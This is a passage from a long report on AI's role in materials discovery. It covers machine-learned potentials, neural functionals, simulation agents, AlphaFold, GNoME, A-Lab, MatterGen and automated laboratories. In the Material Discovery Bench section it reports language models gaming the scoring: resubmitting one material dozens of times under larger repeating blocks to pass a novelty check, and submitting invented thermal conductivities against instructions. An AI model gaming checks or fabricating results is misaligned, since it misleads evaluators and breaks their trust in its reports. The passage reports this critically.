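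The choice of training examples also introduces errors. If nearly all the examples show atoms near their stable positions, the model underestimates how much energy it takes to move them away. This error, called softening, makes defects look too easy to form and barriers look too low. Creed and colleagues cite a benchmark in which potentials had an energy error of 0.008 eV but got barriers wrong by about 0.74 eV. At room temperature, a barrier error of that size changes the predicted rate by a factor of nearly three trillion. A low average error over thousands of ordinary arrangements is therefore little evidence that a model is accurate for the one rare arrangement at the top of the barrier. Adding distorted and high-temperature structures to the training data largely corrects the softening, but predictions for reactions between unfamiliar chemicals remain unreliable.

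Surfaces and interfaces are also difficult for models that use only an atom's near neighbours, because these models leave out much of the effect of distant electric charges. Those distant effects tend to cancel in the middle of a uniform liquid, but not at a surface. Some newer models calculate the long-range forces explicitly, and others do well on standard tests just by using a larger neighbourhood, so this limit may be temporary.

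Strongly interacting electrons are harder to model. In some materials, including the copper oxide superconductors, no single arrangement of the electrons is even approximately right. Ordinary DFT often fails badly for these materials, and the usual coupled-cluster method has trouble too, so there is no large body of reliable data to train on. Luise and colleagues say that generating such data at scale will require scientific and computational advances.

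Simulations are also limited in size and time. Creed and colleagues report that a simulation with a large general-purpose model may become infeasible above roughly 50,000 atoms, even on a modern graphics processor. In iron, that many atoms make a cube about 8 nanometres across, while the grains in ordinary steel are often thousands of nanometres wide. Researchers can train a smaller model to imitate the large one for a single material. The smaller models run 10 to 100 times faster with only slightly larger errors in the forces, and some can simulate a million atoms.

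Long timescales are harder to reach because each step of a simulation depends on the one before, so adding more computers doesn't help much. A step covers about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. If a computer takes one millisecond per step, simulating a microsecond takes 12 days, and simulating a second takes about 32,000 years. QuesTek's engineers had to heat-treat their steel for far longer than any such simulation could cover. Researchers usually get around this limit by calculating the energy barriers and working out the rates from them, but the rates are exponentially sensitive to small errors in the barriers.

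### The best results of 2025 and 2026

The training sets have become very large. Meta's OMat24 holds around 100 million DFT calculations on inorganic materials, and Meta later released OMol25, a large collection for molecules. But Creed and colleagues report that models trained on only 400,000 carefully chosen structures matched or beat models trained on OMat24. This is likely because the large collections contain redundant data and mix calculations made with different settings.

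The leading models were almost level in June 2026 on Matbench Discovery, the main public ranking of these potentials. Creed and colleagues warn that small gains at the top may now reflect flaws in the reference data rather than better models. The reference data is also mostly DFT, so a perfect score would show that a model reproduces DFT very well, but not that its predictions are right about real materials or that anyone could make the materials it predicts.

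Progress on DFT itself may therefore matter more. Luise and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, trained a neural network called Skala to supply the unknown functional. They used about 400,000 energy differences, most of them from very accurate wave-function calculations on small molecules. On a standard collection of 55 chemistry tests, Skala's weighted average error is 2.8 kilocalories per mole (0.12 eV), against 3.2 for the best hybrid functional in the comparison. A rival neural functional has reached 2.5, but its developers trained it on part of the collection. On a graphics processor, Skala takes at most about 30% longer to evaluate than a good fast functional, while hybrids take three to six times as long as Skala.

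Skala's accuracy is uneven. For the energy needed to pull small molecules apart into atoms, its average error is 0.92 kilocalories per mole on the 183 well-behaved cases out of 200, which is within chemical accuracy. On the set of reaction barriers described earlier, its error is 1.75 kilocalories per mole (0.08 eV), and three of the four hybrids do slightly better. Most of the molecules in these tests contain no transition metals, the group that includes iron, nickel and copper. In a preliminary test on such metals, Skala was only about as good as established functionals. It is an advance for organic chemistry, but there is little evidence yet that it would help with steel.

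### Agents that run simulations

Most chemists and materials scientists can't run these simulations without specialist help, and AI agents are beginning to change that. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (August 2026) presented a system that handles a molecular dynamics study from start to finish. Vriza, Kornu and colleagues (2025) explain how it works in *Multi-agentic AI framework for end-to-end atomistic simulations*. A user types a request, such as the melting point of an alloy. One agent builds the crystal, another finds a suitable potential on the web, and others write the input file, send the job to a supercomputer and analyse the output. If the program crashes, a reviewing agent reads the error log and corrects the input file. For melting, a model that can interpret images assesses from a picture of the atoms whether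 half of them have become liquid.

Vriza and colleagues tested the system on gold, iron, titanium, silicon and two alloys. The agents' value for the energy that binds each solid together matched a human expert's exactly in five cases and differed by 0.018% in the sixth. The expert used the same starting structure and potential as the agents, so the test shows that the agents can operate the software but doesn't show whether their answers are right about real materials. Vriza and colleagues say that the choice of potential affects the results more than anything else and still needs human oversight.

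A second Argonne system, ChemGraph, does similar work for chemistry. According to AZoM's *ChemGraph Brings AI Agents to Automate Complex Chemistry Workflows*, a computational chemistry study often takes doctoral-level knowledge and dozens of steps. Not everyone trusts a language model with all of those steps, and *ChatAtom* (2026) describes a family of systems in which the language model mainly plans, while conventional software runs and checks the simulation.

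Agents can also reduce the number of simulations needed. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Large Language Model Reasoning for Autonomous Functional Materials Discovery* (Rothfarb, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that reason about which catalysts to simulate next. On two problems, the agents needed up to 90% fewer simulations than trial and error. A good chemist would also beat trial and error, so the gain over normal practice is probably smaller.

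### AlphaFold

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is the best evidence that computation can replace a slow and difficult experiment. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. To measure that shape, biologists usually have to purify the protein, then often crystallise it and work out the shape from how the crystals scatter X-rays. This can take months or years, and sometimes fails. AlphaFold 2 often takes only minutes or hours. In a blind test in 2020, where competitors couldn't see the measured shapes, its typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about 0.1 nanometres, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best team's error was nearly three times as large.

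AlphaFold 2 predicts protein structures from patterns in data, not by solving the equations of quantum mechanics. It learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that biologists started in 1971 and that held about 170,000 measured structures by the time AlphaFold 2 was tested. It also uses the sequences of related proteins from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. These sequences are in effect the results of an enormous number of natural experiments, which biologists could collect by sequencing DNA.

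Predicting protein structures was also unusually well suited to machine learning. Nearly all proteins use the same 20 amino acids, a measured structure gives a clear right answer, and regular blind tests since 1994 have shown which methods work. Few other fields have spent decades preparing a problem so well, and the people involved in 1971 weren't doing it with AI in mind.

AlphaFold 2 normally predicts a single shape for a protein, although many proteins work by moving between several shapes and some have no fixed shape. It doesn't show how the chain folds or reliably predict what a single mutation will do. A later version, AlphaFold 3, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and small molecules, but it too relies heavily on measured structures. Biologists still measure structures, but for many proteins they now start with a good prediction, which they often use to help interpret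 the data.

### Which materials problems have comparable data?

Predicting crystal structures is the closest match to predicting protein structures. Chemists have measured and archived the structures of more than a million organic and metal-organic crystals and at least 200,000 inorganic ones. Together with huge sets of density functional theory (DFT) calculations, these give models plenty of data for learning to predict how atoms will pack and which arrangement has the lowest energy. The problem is still broader than it is for proteins because inorganic chemists combine some 90 elements instead of 20 amino acids, and models have no evolutionary record from which to infer which atoms touch.

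Much less data exists for most of what engineers want to know. Zhiling Zheng's work on water-harvesting crystals, for example, relied on only about 4,000 published examples. A metal's strength, fatigue and corrosion depend on impurities and on how the manufacturer heated and worked it, so a database that lists only composition lacks much of the information needed to predict them. Companies often keep their best measurements private, as QuesTek could with its own databases. Hardly any measurements exist for the mechanosynthesis that molecular manufacturing would rely on.

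DFT can fill some of these gaps by generating a million new examples without any lab work, an option protein researchers never really had. But a model trained only on these calculations can't be more accurate than DFT itself. AlphaFold learned from measurements, so the accuracy of a density functional did not limit it. This difference is fairly unimportant for perfect crystals. However, Creed and colleagues say that today's potentials are not accurate enough for certain layered nanomaterials, whose behaviour can depend on energy differences of about 0.001 eV.

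### Can theory make experiments unnecessary?

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal argues in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023) that computation can't replace experiments. The equations are too hard to solve exactly, so researchers have to use approximations, and the better ones become too slow as the system grows. High-quality simulations can take days or weeks even on a supercomputer. Experiments also fail for reasons that the simulation left out, such as a colleague accidentally contaminating the samples.

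One of titotal's examples is a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface, a small first step towards molecular manufacturing. In a DFT study, the tool bonded the pair to the surface easily, but when it pulled away, taking the carbon with it required less energy than leaving it behind. In simulations of the motion, the germanium-tipped version failed to leave the carbon in place four times out of five. In a later and more advanced simulation, it succeeded every time, which titotal finds hard to believe. An experiment could have settled the matter, but the project's only experimental group couldn't get good enough images of the diamond surface and switched to silicon.

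This example supports titotal well, because two respectable simulations gave opposite answers and more thought didn't show which was right. But the example is old, and it involves main-group elements, where Skala has improved most, so newer methods might well agree with one another. No calculation of the reaction, however accurate, would have revealed the trouble with imaging the surface.

A prediction can be useful without being exact, as AlphaFold shows. A designer can also choose problems in which the errors are too small to change the answer. Suppose a chemist calculates that the reaction she wants has a barrier 0.5 eV lower than the reaction she is trying to avoid. At room temperature it should run about 250 million times as fast. If the calculation is wrong by 0.1 eV on each barrier, and both errors made the gap look wider than it is, the true gap is 0.3 eV and the reaction she wants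 still runs about 100,000 times as fast. With a calculated gap of 0.1 eV, the same errors could make the unwanted reaction the faster one. A more capable AI could search a huge number of designs for those with wide margins, even without better physics.

I think this reply shows that computation can be useful even when its equations are inexact, but titotal doesn't deny that. He accepts that machine learning can speed up some calculations and make larger ones possible. In 2023, AI helped his own research mainly with writing code and bureaucratic applications, and the potentials and functionals available now suggest that this understated what was coming. He claims that some experiments will always be necessary, and wide margins don't change that. The chemist can only calculate margins against the side reactions she has thought of. A stray hydrogen atom or an unexpected rearrangement of the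 surface could still ruin the design, and usually the quickest way to find out is to try it.

The main disagreement is about how many experiments computation can't replace. In a comment on titotal's post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo says he is torn about whether vastly more capable AI systems would be limited mainly by laboratory data for refining their simulations or by computing power for running them. His uncertainty seems reasonable, and the answer probably differs from field to field. Computation already replaces nearly all the measurements a researcher would otherwise make to find the energy of an ordinary crystal, but when engineers study the fatigue life of a new steel, it mostly helps them decide which samples to make.

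Experiments can also reduce the need for later experiments. Creed and colleagues describe potentials that researchers corrected using measured X-ray spectra or mechanical properties, which also made the potentials more accurate for other properties. A laboratory with very capable AI might therefore spend less time testing its favourite candidates and more time collecting the measurements that would most improve its models. Protein researchers took five decades to build such a collection. A deliberate effort with better instruments should be much faster, but the need for experiments would fall substantially only after those measurements had been made.

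## How many of the materials that AI proposed have been made?

AI programs have proposed millions of new crystals since 2023, and laboratories have confirmed only a tiny fraction of them. Chemists made nearly all of the confirmed ones without using the predictions. Laboratories have probably never tried to make most of the others, so the small fraction is weak evidence of how many could be made. Better evidence comes from the few laboratories that tried to make the crystals on a list of predictions.

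### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

The best-known list comes from GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration), a system that Google DeepMind announced in November 2023. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways it generates candidates. It swaps elements in known crystals, which gave more than a billion candidates, or it starts from a chemical formula alone and tries 100 random arrangements of the atoms. A neural network estimates which candidates are stable, and the researchers run DFT only on the promising ones, add the results to the training data and repeat the cycle. Over six rounds, the share of selected candidates that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to over 80% for element swaps, and from under 3% to 33% for candidates generated from a formula alone.

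The search found 2.2 million crystals that were stable compared with everything in the older databases. When Merchant and colleagues compared the new crystals with one another, most turned out to have lower-energy alternatives, and only about 381,000 were still predicted to be stable. The previous total of stable crystals was 48,000. The team checked the crystals made of two or three elements by recalculating them with a more accurate functional, and 84% remained stable.

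The experimental evidence for GNoME's predictions comes from comparing them with crystals that other researchers made. GNoME started from databases as they stood in March 2021, and chemists kept making crystals after that date. Merchant and colleagues found that 736 of the structures in the main archive of inorganic crystals matched ones that GNoME had arrived at independently. This is good evidence that the method can find real crystals, but it doesn't give a success rate, because chemists choose compounds that they expect to form and rarely publish the ones that didn't. Google DeepMind (2023) accurately described the 736 as concurrent work by outside researchers, but the number is easy to misread as a count of materials that chemists made because GNoME suggested them. The number made for that reason is probably much smaller. In a slide presentation, Google DeepMind (2024) cited work by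 Miura and colleagues as a case of chemists using the GNoME database to make new materials.

### What two chemists found in the list

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at UC Santa Barbara, checked part of the list by hand. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), they argue that a predicted material should be credible (somebody could make it), novel (more than a trivial variation on a known compound) and useful. They found little evidence of compounds that met all three conditions.

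Some entries fail for simple reasons. More than 18,000 contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that exist only in minute quantities, and about 23,500 others contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together they make up about 11% of the list. One proposed fluoride has 30 fluorine atoms for every two metal atoms, and many of the fluorine atoms sit in the crystal as molecules of fluorine gas, which are not found in any known fluoride.

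Novelty was a bigger problem. Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten entries at random and found a known crystal with essentially the same structure for each. Ten is a small sample, but the chance of ten matches would be below 5% if fewer than about three-quarters of the list resembled known structures. The symmetries across the whole list also look odd. Its four most common symmetry types all lack a centre of symmetry and cover about a third of the entries, whereas only one of the 24 most common types among known crystals lacks a centre, and it covers about 1%. In *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery*, Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern about computer-generated proposals in general, which they say lack a calibrated comparison with the chemistry that experiments have realised.

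Even so, Cheetham and Seshadri think the overall compositions are credible and the approach is sound, and they expect the list to contain some truly new compounds. In earlier work they had concluded that most materials breakthroughs came from exploring compounds that chemists already knew, so a longer list of real compounds would help even if most of them had known structures. The search also looked only for stability, so usefulness is a demanding standard to judge it by. But Cheetham and Seshadri are right that GNoME produced a list of proposed compounds, and that Merchant and colleagues claimed too much with the phrase "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

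### How disorder misleads predictions and measurements

The strange symmetry statistics come mainly from disorder. In a disordered crystal, two or more elements share a set of positions at random, instead of each having its own set as in an ordered crystal. One GNoME entry, TbSmSeO₂, puts terbium and samarium atoms in separate positions, although the two elements have the same charge and almost the same size. Cheetham and Seshadri consider it virtually certain that the two elements would mix, and the mixed crystal would have the same structure as a lanthanum compound that chemists described in 1960.

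DFT misses this because it can't place half an atom of each element in one position, so it has to assign every position to a single element. Databases also compare energies at absolute zero, where randomness has no advantage. At higher temperatures, nature favours the arrangement with the lowest free energy,

*F* = *E* − *TS*

where *E* is the energy, *T* the temperature and *S* the entropy, which is larger when there are more ways to arrange the atoms. If two elements share a set of positions equally and at random, the term *TS* rises by *kT* ln 2 for each position. At 1,000 K, a fairly ordinary furnace temperature, that comes to 0.060 eV. Two of the five atoms in TbSmSeO₂ sit in such positions, so disorder lowers the free energy by about 0.024 eV per atom. The ordered crystal wins only if its energy is lower by more than that, which is unlikely for two elements as similar as terbium and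 samarium. When the sample cools, the atoms usually can't move far enough to sort themselves out.

The same problem makes measurements hard to interpret. Chemists usually identify a powder by X-ray diffraction. The powder scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, producing a pattern of peaks that depends on how the layers of atoms repeat. If two elements take separate positions, the arrangement often repeats over a longer distance, which adds a few extra, mostly weak peaks. Software then adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated peaks fit the measured ones (Rietveld refinement). If the software is given only the predicted, ordered structure, a disordered sample may fit almost as well, and the software will identify it as the predicted crystal. The chemist may then announce a new ordered compound after making a disordered one that was already known.

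Sometimes even a careful person can't tell whether a material's atoms are ordered. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026, *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*) made two alloys of aluminium, iron and cobalt. Iron and cobalt atoms differ by only one electron, so the extra peaks produced by ordering would have at most 0.04% of the intensity of the strongest peak. They also note that about half of the entries in the main archive of inorganic structures have some disorder, so a prediction method that ignores disorder will often be wrong.

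### A-Lab and its correction

On the day the GNoME paper appeared, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues at Berkeley published *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023). It describes A-Lab, a laboratory in which robots mix powders, heat them and measure the products. The team gave A-Lab 58 compounds that two databases, one of them DeepMind's, listed as stable or nearly so, and originally reported that it had made 41 of them in 17 days.

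Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their co-workers then re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that A-Lab hadn't made any new materials (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*). About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered versions of the predicted ordered compounds, and other chemists had already reported most of the rest.

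In *Author Correction*, published in January 2026, the Berkeley team (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) write that "new" meant new to A-Lab's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They refitted the remaining 40 patterns by hand and judged that A-Lab had been right about 36 and that the data couldn't settle the other four. The corrected figure is 36 of 57, or 63%.

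The two sides still count successes differently. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of the target as a success, on the grounds that the databases list only ordered structures, even where the real compound may be partly disordered. Leeman and colleagues regard the disordered compound as a different material. The Berkeley definition is reasonable for testing whether a robot can make a compound from a list, but poor for testing whether the list contains new materials, because a disordered product may be a compound that someone made decades ago. The correction doesn't state how many of the 36, if any, are new.

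### Why a stable compound may fail to form

For three of the 17 compounds that A-Lab couldn't make, the calculation was probably at fault. DFT gives lanthanum manganese oxide, LaMnO₃, an energy so high that it should decompose, yet chemists have made it many times. That error made a neighbouring compound look more stable than it probably is, and every attempt to make that compound produced LaMnO₃ instead. Another target was known from the start to be less stable than competing compounds. In one case an ingredient evaporated, and in another the sample melted and set as a glass.

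The remaining 11 reactions were too slow. Mixed powders usually react two at a time, and each reaction releases some energy. If the first reactions release nearly all of it, too little is left to drive the intermediate compounds to react further, and the process stalls before the target forms. In one example from Szymanski and colleagues, the first recipe for a calcium iron phosphate produced two intermediates that were only 0.008 eV per atom above the target. Different ingredients produced an intermediate that left 0.077 eV per atom for the last step, and the yield rose by about 70%. The target was equally stable in both cases. Stability calculations compare only the start and end of a reaction, so they can't predict which intermediates will form along the way.

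A-Lab's software proposed recipes by analogy with published ones, and these produced 30 of its 36 successes. But only 30% of the 353 recipes that A-Lab tried produced their target. Some of the compounds that it failed to make can be made with steps that a human chemist would routinely take. A-Lab heated each sample for four hours, and two more targets formed when the researchers reground some of the failed samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures.

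### MatterGen's one compound

Microsoft's MatterGen, published in 2025, is a generative model that designs crystals by starting from a random arrangement of atoms and removing the randomness step by step. According to Khan (2026), in *How AI and Automation Are Changing Materials Discovery*, Microsoft trained it on about 608,000 stable structures and reported that its proposals were more than twice as likely to be both new and stable as those of earlier generative models.

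To test MatterGen, Microsoft's collaborators made one of its proposals, a tantalum chromium oxide (TaCr₂O₆). Its measured stiffness was within 20% of the value the researchers had asked for. But tantalum and chromium atoms were mixed across positions that the prediction had assigned to one element or the other, and Di Gianluca and colleagues note that chemists had already made this disordered compound in 1971. Juelsholt (2026) adds in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that the compound was in MatterGen's training data.

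The stiffness result holds despite this criticism, because the sample's stiffness was close to the target. But the result shows less than it first seemed to, because a database search could in principle have found a known compound with roughly the right stiffness. One sample is also far too few to show how reliably MatterGen meets its targets.

Older methods compete strongly with generative AI. *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* compares four generative techniques with two simpler ones. It reports that replacing ions in known compounds with similar ions was better at producing new stable materials, although many of the new materials closely resembled the known compounds. The generative models were better at proposing new structural frameworks. With enough training data, they could also be better at hitting a target property, which is what MatterGen was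 designed to do.

### Language models as materials designers

General-purpose language models can now do much of this design work too. In August 2026, the company Discovered Materials was publishing results from *Material Discovery Bench*, a test in which seven models searched for a new insulator for computer chips. Engineers want to stack memory and processors directly on top of each other, but the stacks overheat because the insulating layers conduct heat badly. The test therefore requires a material with a thermal conductivity above 20 watts per metre-kelvin (roughly 20 times that of window glass), a dielectric constant below 10, a Young's modulus of at least 20 gigapascals and a shear modulus of at least 6 gigapascals. The crystal must also be dynamically stable, meaning that its atoms spring back after being pushed slightly out of place.

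Each run used 30 to 100 million tokens (word fragments). All seven models found materials that passed the computer tests, and together they found more than 500. The company also asked for a recipe for depositing each material as a thin film, but only one recipe seemed worth trying.

| Model | Materials that passed the computer tests, per run | Recipes with critical flaws | Recipes worth little hope | Plausible recipes |
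|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 65 | 14 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.4 | 214 | 10 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.0 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.7 | 143 | 20 | 0 |

The other three models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, found 3.0, 2.8 and 1.3 materials per run and produced no plausible recipes. The most common flaw was that the recipe had no reasonable route to the desired crystal. Some recipes would have been dangerous to try. In August the company was still trying to make the one material with a plausible recipe.

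Some models also gamed the scoring. In an earlier run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times by describing it with larger and larger repeating blocks, which got past a check that tested only whether the block was new. Claude Opus 5 did the same thing ten times in one run. In another run, Fable 5 made 15 submissions in a row with invented thermal conductivities, although it had been told to give measured values and warned that the grader would recompute them. It also counted each of a series of thin diamond-like films as another candidate, though they differed mainly in thickness. Cheetham and Seshadri made a similar complaint about GNoME, which suggests that the number of "new materials" is a bad score to optimise, whether for a language model or a research group.

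These results come from a company's own web page, and a language model graded the recipes. Human experts wrote the grading criteria and checked the grader against their own judgement, but nobody has tested the rejected recipes in a laboratory. A bad recipe also doesn't prove that a material can't be made, since a better recipe may exist. The company's listed criteria for materials include dynamic stability but not whether the crystal could lower its energy by decomposing, so the targets may include many materials that no recipe would produce. Without human chemists' scores on the same task, it's hard to tell how much of the failure comes from the models' poor grasp of synthesis and how much from impossible targets.

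### How often predicted compounds form

Several groups have tried to make predicted compounds in the laboratory and reported how many formed. Di Gianluca and colleagues summarise the earlier attempts and add their own. They chose 34 compounds that three large databases listed as stable or nearly stable, and tried to make each one by melting its elements together with an electric arc.

| Compounds tested | Attempted | Formed | New to science |
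|---|---|---|---|
| One family of 18-electron compounds (Gautier and co-workers) | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Sulfides and selenides (Narayan and co-workers) | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Database targets (Prein and co-workers) | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| A-Lab, as corrected | 57 | 36, counting partly disordered ones | None, according to Leeman and colleagues |
| Database targets (Di Gianluca and colleagues) | 34 | 8 | 3 |

Most of these predictions came from DFT searches with little or no AI. But AI systems usually estimate stability with the same kind of calculation, so their proposals should have much the same problems.

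Success rates for predicted compounds vary widely, from 15 out of 16 to none out of 15. Gautier and co-workers chose a family that chemists already understood well, and computed the rival compounds for each target themselves. At least six of their products were very stable, with energies 0.13 eV per atom or more below those of any rival mixture, about five times the typical margin among the compounds that formed in the newest test.

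Di Gianluca and colleagues made eight ordered crystals with the right composition, though two had a different structure from the one predicted. Chemists had already reported three of the eight, even though the team had tried to screen out known compounds. By a strict standard, three were new: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. Ten other targets formed disordered relatives of the predicted crystal, and eleven separated into mixtures of other compounds. Of the 31 targets that appeared in more than one database, 14 were stable according to one and unstable according to another.

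Three quick checks would have raised the success rate from 24% to 73% without any new DFT calculations. The first uses a model to estimate the probability of disorder from the chemical formula alone. The second looks up whether the compound is predicted to be stable in one particular database, and the third uses a machine-learned potential to test whether it is dynamically stable. Eleven of the 34 targets pass all three checks, and eight of those formed. None of the other 23 did. The researchers chose these checks after seeing the results, so the improvement on a fresh list will probably be smaller. A-Lab's successes also showed no clear relation to calculated stability, which is a reason not to rely on the energy margin.

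Chemists have made 2% of the more than 50,000 phases that DFT surveys had proposed, according to a figure cited in *Beyond Structure* (2026). Laboratories have limited time and have probably never tried to make most of the rest. The 2% therefore reflects their interest and capacity as much as the quality of the predictions, and is not comparable with the rates above.

### Have any outperformed existing materials?

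A new compound is useful to an engineer only if it does something better or more cheaply than existing materials. The published accounts of GNoME, A-Lab and MatterGen don't report one that does. Merchant and colleagues identified 528 promising lithium conductors for batteries, but only by calculation, and Cheetham and Seshadri point out that the compositions highlighted in the paper contain elements that tend to break down at battery voltages. A-Lab checked whether its compounds had formed, but its paper reports no test of how well they would work in a device.

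Some later projects have aimed more directly at performance. WashU reports only simulated performance for the ten water-harvesting crystals from Zhiling Zheng's team. In July 2026, chemists working with a language model reported that they had made Ba₃PtO₅, a barium platinum oxide with a new type of structure. This is the kind of real discovery that critics had asked for, though nobody has yet shown a use for the compound.

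The clearest improvement in a measured property came from a mixture rather than a new crystal. Khan reports that Dunia Innovations, a company in Berlin, ran more than 2,500 electrochemical tests on additives for supercapacitors, devices that store charge for quick release. The company used models to propose formulations and robots to test them, and the best one raised the capacitance by 45%. This is the company's own figure, and the gain may not hold up in a finished product. But mixing known ingredients in new proportions avoids much of the difficulty in the GNoME and A-Lab work, because nobody has to work out how to make a compound that has never existed.

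## How much faster are automated laboratories?

Automated laboratories can speed up research in two ways. Good software reduces the number of experiments needed, and robots that work day and night run more each day. These gains multiply, so a laboratory that needs a sixth as many experiments and runs ten times as many a day would finish 60 times faster. NC State, a university in North Carolina that builds such laboratories, claims they make discovery up to 100 times faster. AZoM's *Smart Laboratories Use Autonomous Technology to Uncover New Scientific Material* puts the potential speed-up at tens to hundreds of times. Measured speed-ups are mostly smaller, and they usually cover only one of the two gains.

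### The closed loop

In an automated laboratory, the result of each experiment helps determine the next one, an arrangement engineers call a closed loop. *Self-Driving Laboratories for Development of New Functional Materials and Optimizing Known Reactions* describes the cycle at Ada, a laboratory that makes thin films for solar cells. Robots mix an ink, spread it on a spinning plate and heat the film. They then photograph the film and measure how it absorbs light and how well it conducts electricity. Software calculates how easily charge moves through the film and chooses the next recipe.

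Ada's software chooses each new recipe by Bayesian optimisation, the most common way of weighing promising recipes against uncertain ones. This method usually uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar recipes give similar results. Its predictions are therefore more certain for recipes close to those the laboratory has already tried.

A rule then turns each prediction into a score. One popular score is the expected improvement, the average amount by which a recipe would beat the best result so far if any shortfall counts as zero. For a prediction *μ* with standard deviation *σ*, and a best result so far of *b*,

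expected improvement = (*μ* − *b*)Φ(*z*) + *σφ*(*z*), with *z* = (*μ* − *b*)/*σ*

where *φ*(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z* and Φ(*z*) is the area under it to the left of *z*.

Suppose a chemist wants the brightest possible nanocrystals, the best batch so far scored 70, and three recipes are left to try.

| Recipe | Predicted brightness | Standard deviation | Chance of beating 70 | Expected improvement |
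|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 1 | 98% | 2.0 |
| B | 66 | 10 | 34% | 2.3 |
| C | 55 | 10 | 7% | 0.3 |

The software picks B. B will probably turn out worse than A, but it could beat the current best by a lot, whereas A could beat it only slightly. The robots make B, and it scores 61. Because C is similar to B, the model lowers its prediction for C from 55 to 52 and its standard deviation from 10 to 8, and C's expected improvement falls to about 0.03. A uses different ingredients, so its expected improvement stays at 2.0 and the robots make it next. If B had scored 82, A would not have been worth making, because it almost certainly couldn't reach that score.

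### How many experiments the software saves

The best evidence on the first gain is the survey by Adesiji and colleagues, which lists 33 acceleration factors ranging from 1.3 to 100. The median is 6, which means the software needed a sixth as many experiments as the reference method.

In most of these comparisons the reference method is random sampling, which no competent chemist would use. The survey also includes two comparisons with people. In one, experts took 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for a synthesis, and the software took ten. In the other, 50 chemists and an optimiser each tried to raise a reaction's yield by varying ten of its features. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the optimiser had overtaken them on average. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions in the dataset, which none of the chemists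 did. Software therefore seems to help most when there are too many variables for a person to keep track of. The acceleration factors in the survey also tend to rise with the number of variables.

Only seven of the 33 figures come from running both sets of experiments in a laboratory. Their median is 18, higher than the overall figure, but the sample is small and several of the seven use a grid of evenly spaced recipes as the reference. The other 26 come from replaying old data or querying a computer model. The factor of 100, for example, comes from a simulation based on Ada's data, in which 100 guided samples did as well as 10,000 random ones. Adesiji and colleagues found that only 40% of 111 studies of automated laboratories reported any direct attempt to measure performance. The published figures may well be too high, because a team whose software did badly has little reason to publish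 the comparison.

The gap between the best result from software-guided experiments and the best from random ones is typically widest after 10 to 20 experiments per variable, or 60 to 120 experiments for a recipe with six variables. It then narrows because random sampling eventually finds good recipes too. Noisy measurements delay the best results, especially when only a narrow range of recipes works well, so the number of experiments the software saves depends partly on how consistently the robots work.

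### How many experiments the robots run

PoLARIS, an automated laboratory at NC State, makes lead-free, light-emitting nanoplatelets, which are sheet-like crystals a few billionths of a metre thick. The work was published in *Nature Communications* in May 2026. According to NC State's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours*, the laboratory ran 120 experiments in a 12-hour campaign, an average of one every six minutes. Researchers chose the starting chemicals and the goal, and the software varied the amounts, the temperature and the reaction time.

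PoLARIS can work this fast because each experiment takes place in a tiny flowing droplet. In a similar machine, described in *Programmable Light-Driven Color Tuning of Perovskite Quantum Dots*, pumps draw up the ingredients one after another and push out a 10-microlitre droplet. Optical detectors measure the light it absorbs and emits while it is still in the tube, so nobody has to collect, dry or mount a sample. The university says people can take years to find a handful of promising materials by traditional methods, but it doesn't report how long a skilled chemist would take with the same droplet equipment. The 12 hours also exclude the time spent designing and building the machine.

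Metals take longer to make and test. *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that Radical AI, a company in New York, can make and characterise more than 25 alloys in a day. But the company told the podcast Latent Space that it had made and characterised 1,200 alloys in six months, an average of between six and seven a day. That is equivalent to 2,400 a year, about five times the target of a US government programme that aimed to create 500 alloys in a year, although the podcast calls it nearly ten times as fast.

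Other figures for the same laboratory don't agree well. In August 2025 the host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Material Abundance* said that the laboratory could run 100 experiments a day, about twice as many as he had done in a year as a research assistant. In 2026, Developments Today's *Materials science is getting its own autonomous lab model* gave a maximum of 50 a day, with 100 as a target for the end of the summer. The sources may be counting different things, since one alloy can go through several experiments. All the figures come from the company or its interviewers, and none shows how thoroughly each alloy was tested. Even so, 1,200 alloys in six months is far more than one person could make by hand.

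Berkeley's A-Lab works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* The article doesn't explain how anyone measured this, and other chemists dispute the lab's early claims to have made new materials. Gerbrand Ceder, the lab's director, says researchers ask different questions when they get answers quickly, and lose interest in a question when they have to wait three months. A measure of speed alone would miss this benefit.

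### A laboratory directed by language models

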